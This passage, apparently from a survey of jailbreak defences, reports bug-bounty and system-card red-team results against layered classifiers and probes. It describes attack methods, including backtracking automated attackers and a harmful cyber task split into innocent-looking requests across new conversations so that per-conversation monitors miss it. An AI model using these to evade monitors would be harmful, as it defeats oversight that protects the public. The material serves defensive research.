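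People tried to break each version by finding one method that worked on eight questions about these weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave.

| System | Computation, relative to the earlier version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
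|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Reply read in context | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but it had only one in 198,000 attempts, which is too few for a precise comparison. At the earlier version's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that reading replies in context helps. However, the test questions and the payments to testers changed between rounds, which may explain some of the difference.

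In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, no tester found a method that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Testers also found none for the version with two classifiers in stages, but experts outside the bounty programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The main results don't separate gradual conversations from other attacks, so they don't show how well the system would stop Crescendo.

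### Current models under attack

Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes an automated test that resembles an attack that adapts to the target's replies and backtracks. A model without safety training tries to get the protected model to help with cyberattacks. It can call the protected model up to 400 times, detect when a safeguard has blocked it, and return to an earlier point in the conversation. A program then checks whether the attack on a test system worked. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

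Outside testers had little success either:

- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 200 questions, half of them harmful and half with both good and bad uses. It got useful information on two, both from the second half.
- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

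Trajectory Labs did get partial help from Fable 5.1. In ten sessions, the testers divided a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never showed the model the overall goal. Four sessions ended in a working exploit, but only with a weaker model supplying the decisive steps. In one of the four, the testers spread the requests over new conversations. A monitor that checks each conversation separately can't detect a goal divided in this way. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided, so the help from Fable 5.1 may have added little.

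These tests cover cybersecurity, where Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards. It did worse on other requests. In Franco's campaign, a small TAP search succeeded against Fable 5.1 on 8.8% of a varied set of harmful requests. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they suggest that protection is strongest in the few areas where developers have added classifiers.

Anthropic also tests the models without those safeguards. In its multi-turn tests, a simulated user gradually steers the conversation towards harm. Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5. In earlier cards, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 over several turns, and that Sonnet 5 tended to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation than previous models did.

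A good system prompt measurably reduces harmful responses. Fable 5.1 failed to give a harmless response to 5.33% of single harmful requests without a system prompt, and to 0.47% with the one on Anthropic's website. Refusals of innocent requests rose from 0% to 0.34%. Anthropic reports that the system prompt also helped in multi-turn tests. But those tests used a simulated user, which is a milder opponent than an attacker with hundreds of tries, and in the adaptive tests of 2025, attacks easily defeated defences that consisted only of a prompt.

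Developers can also patch a known attack quickly. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked, in over 99% of cases, the jailbreak that had led to US export controls on the models. That figure applies to one technique, and an attacker blocked by the classifier will look for another.

### Refusals, computation and privacy

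Because attacks are rare, even a small false alarm rate can affect many innocent people. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are attacks and a monitor catches 90 of them. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it also stops about 10,000 innocent conversations, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. With a rate of 0.05%, it stops about 500 innocent conversations, and about 15% of the alarms are correct.

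False alarms led Anthropic to loosen one of its defences. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that in August the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic accepted more false alarms from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards than from Opus 5's because Fable 5.1 is more capable. Developers choose a different balance for each subject and model, so an attack's success rate against a defence means little without the rate at which that defence blocks harmless requests.

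Computation need not be a serious obstacle. Anthropic's final system needs 3.5% of the computation of its earlier version, which, according to its designers, added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. If the same figure applied here, the final system would add less than 1%. But the probe needs access to the model's internal representations, so a company that rents a model from someone else can't build one. It would have to use a separate monitor, such as THRD, and accept the delay.

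Privacy depends on how much data the monitor has to store. A provider can check a single conversation without storing anything, because each call already contains the earlier messages. But it has to keep records and link them to an account to detect refused prompts that an attacker has deleted, or a task split across several conversations. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use Fable. That may be unacceptable to a hospital or a law firm, and the records could leak.

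### Limiting accounts and retries

Every automated attack depends on repeated tries, which a provider can limit by using account records. The provider could slow down or suspend an account after a set number of blocked prompts, including those that backtracking removes from the conversation the target sees. Anthropic's testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, but they had permission to continue. An ordinary customer who sent thousands of blocked requests would risk losing the account long before reaching that total.

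Limits on suspicious prompts are less effective when the target often complies early. In Franco's test of Fable 5.1, more than half of TAP's successes came in the first round, which sends at most three prompts. A provider that stopped everyone after three suspicious prompts would have prevented less than half of those successes, and would also have stopped many innocent users who rephrased a question after a mistaken refusal. An attacker can also open several accounts or search for a prompt on another model, where the limit doesn't apply. Strict limits are most useful together with a defence that makes success rare, because the attacker then needs many tries.

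### Training on generated attacks

Training on generated attacks could make the target model itself more resistant, and it doesn't require a provider to store conversations. It worked in the tests on image-and-text models and on RedQueen's scenarios, though the RedQueen test used the same scenarios as training.

Protection against familiar attacks may not extend to new ones. Nasr and colleagues found that the three defences they tested that rely on training against existing attacks, including circuit breakers, failed against new ones. They point to earlier research on image recognition, where training gave meaningful protection only if researchers generated new attacks against the model throughout the training. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $g$ for a goal, $A$ for the attacks that the researchers can generate and $L$ for a measure of how badly the model responds, the aim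 is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_g\!\left[\max_{a \in A} L(\theta; a, g)\right].$$

The inner part searches for the attack that works best on the current model, and the outer part changes the model so that this attack fails. The search then has to start again on the changed model. Even in image recognition, this method protected models only against the kinds of attack in $A$.

For language models, each inner search is a full run of an attack such as PAIR or Crescendo. With 10,000 goals and a limit of 90 queries each, PAIR would send up to 900,000 queries to the target in every round of training. The number of queries also rises as training succeeds, because more runs fail and use all 90 queries.

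The researchers also need harmless conversations that resemble the attacks. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse whenever someone asks several related questions about a sensitive subject. A judge also decides which generated attacks succeeded, so its mistakes enter the training data. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless list automated attacks as one way to improve their classifiers' training data. A classifier may be the easier place to start, because it is smaller than the model it protects and a developer can retrain it without changing how that model answers ordinary questions.
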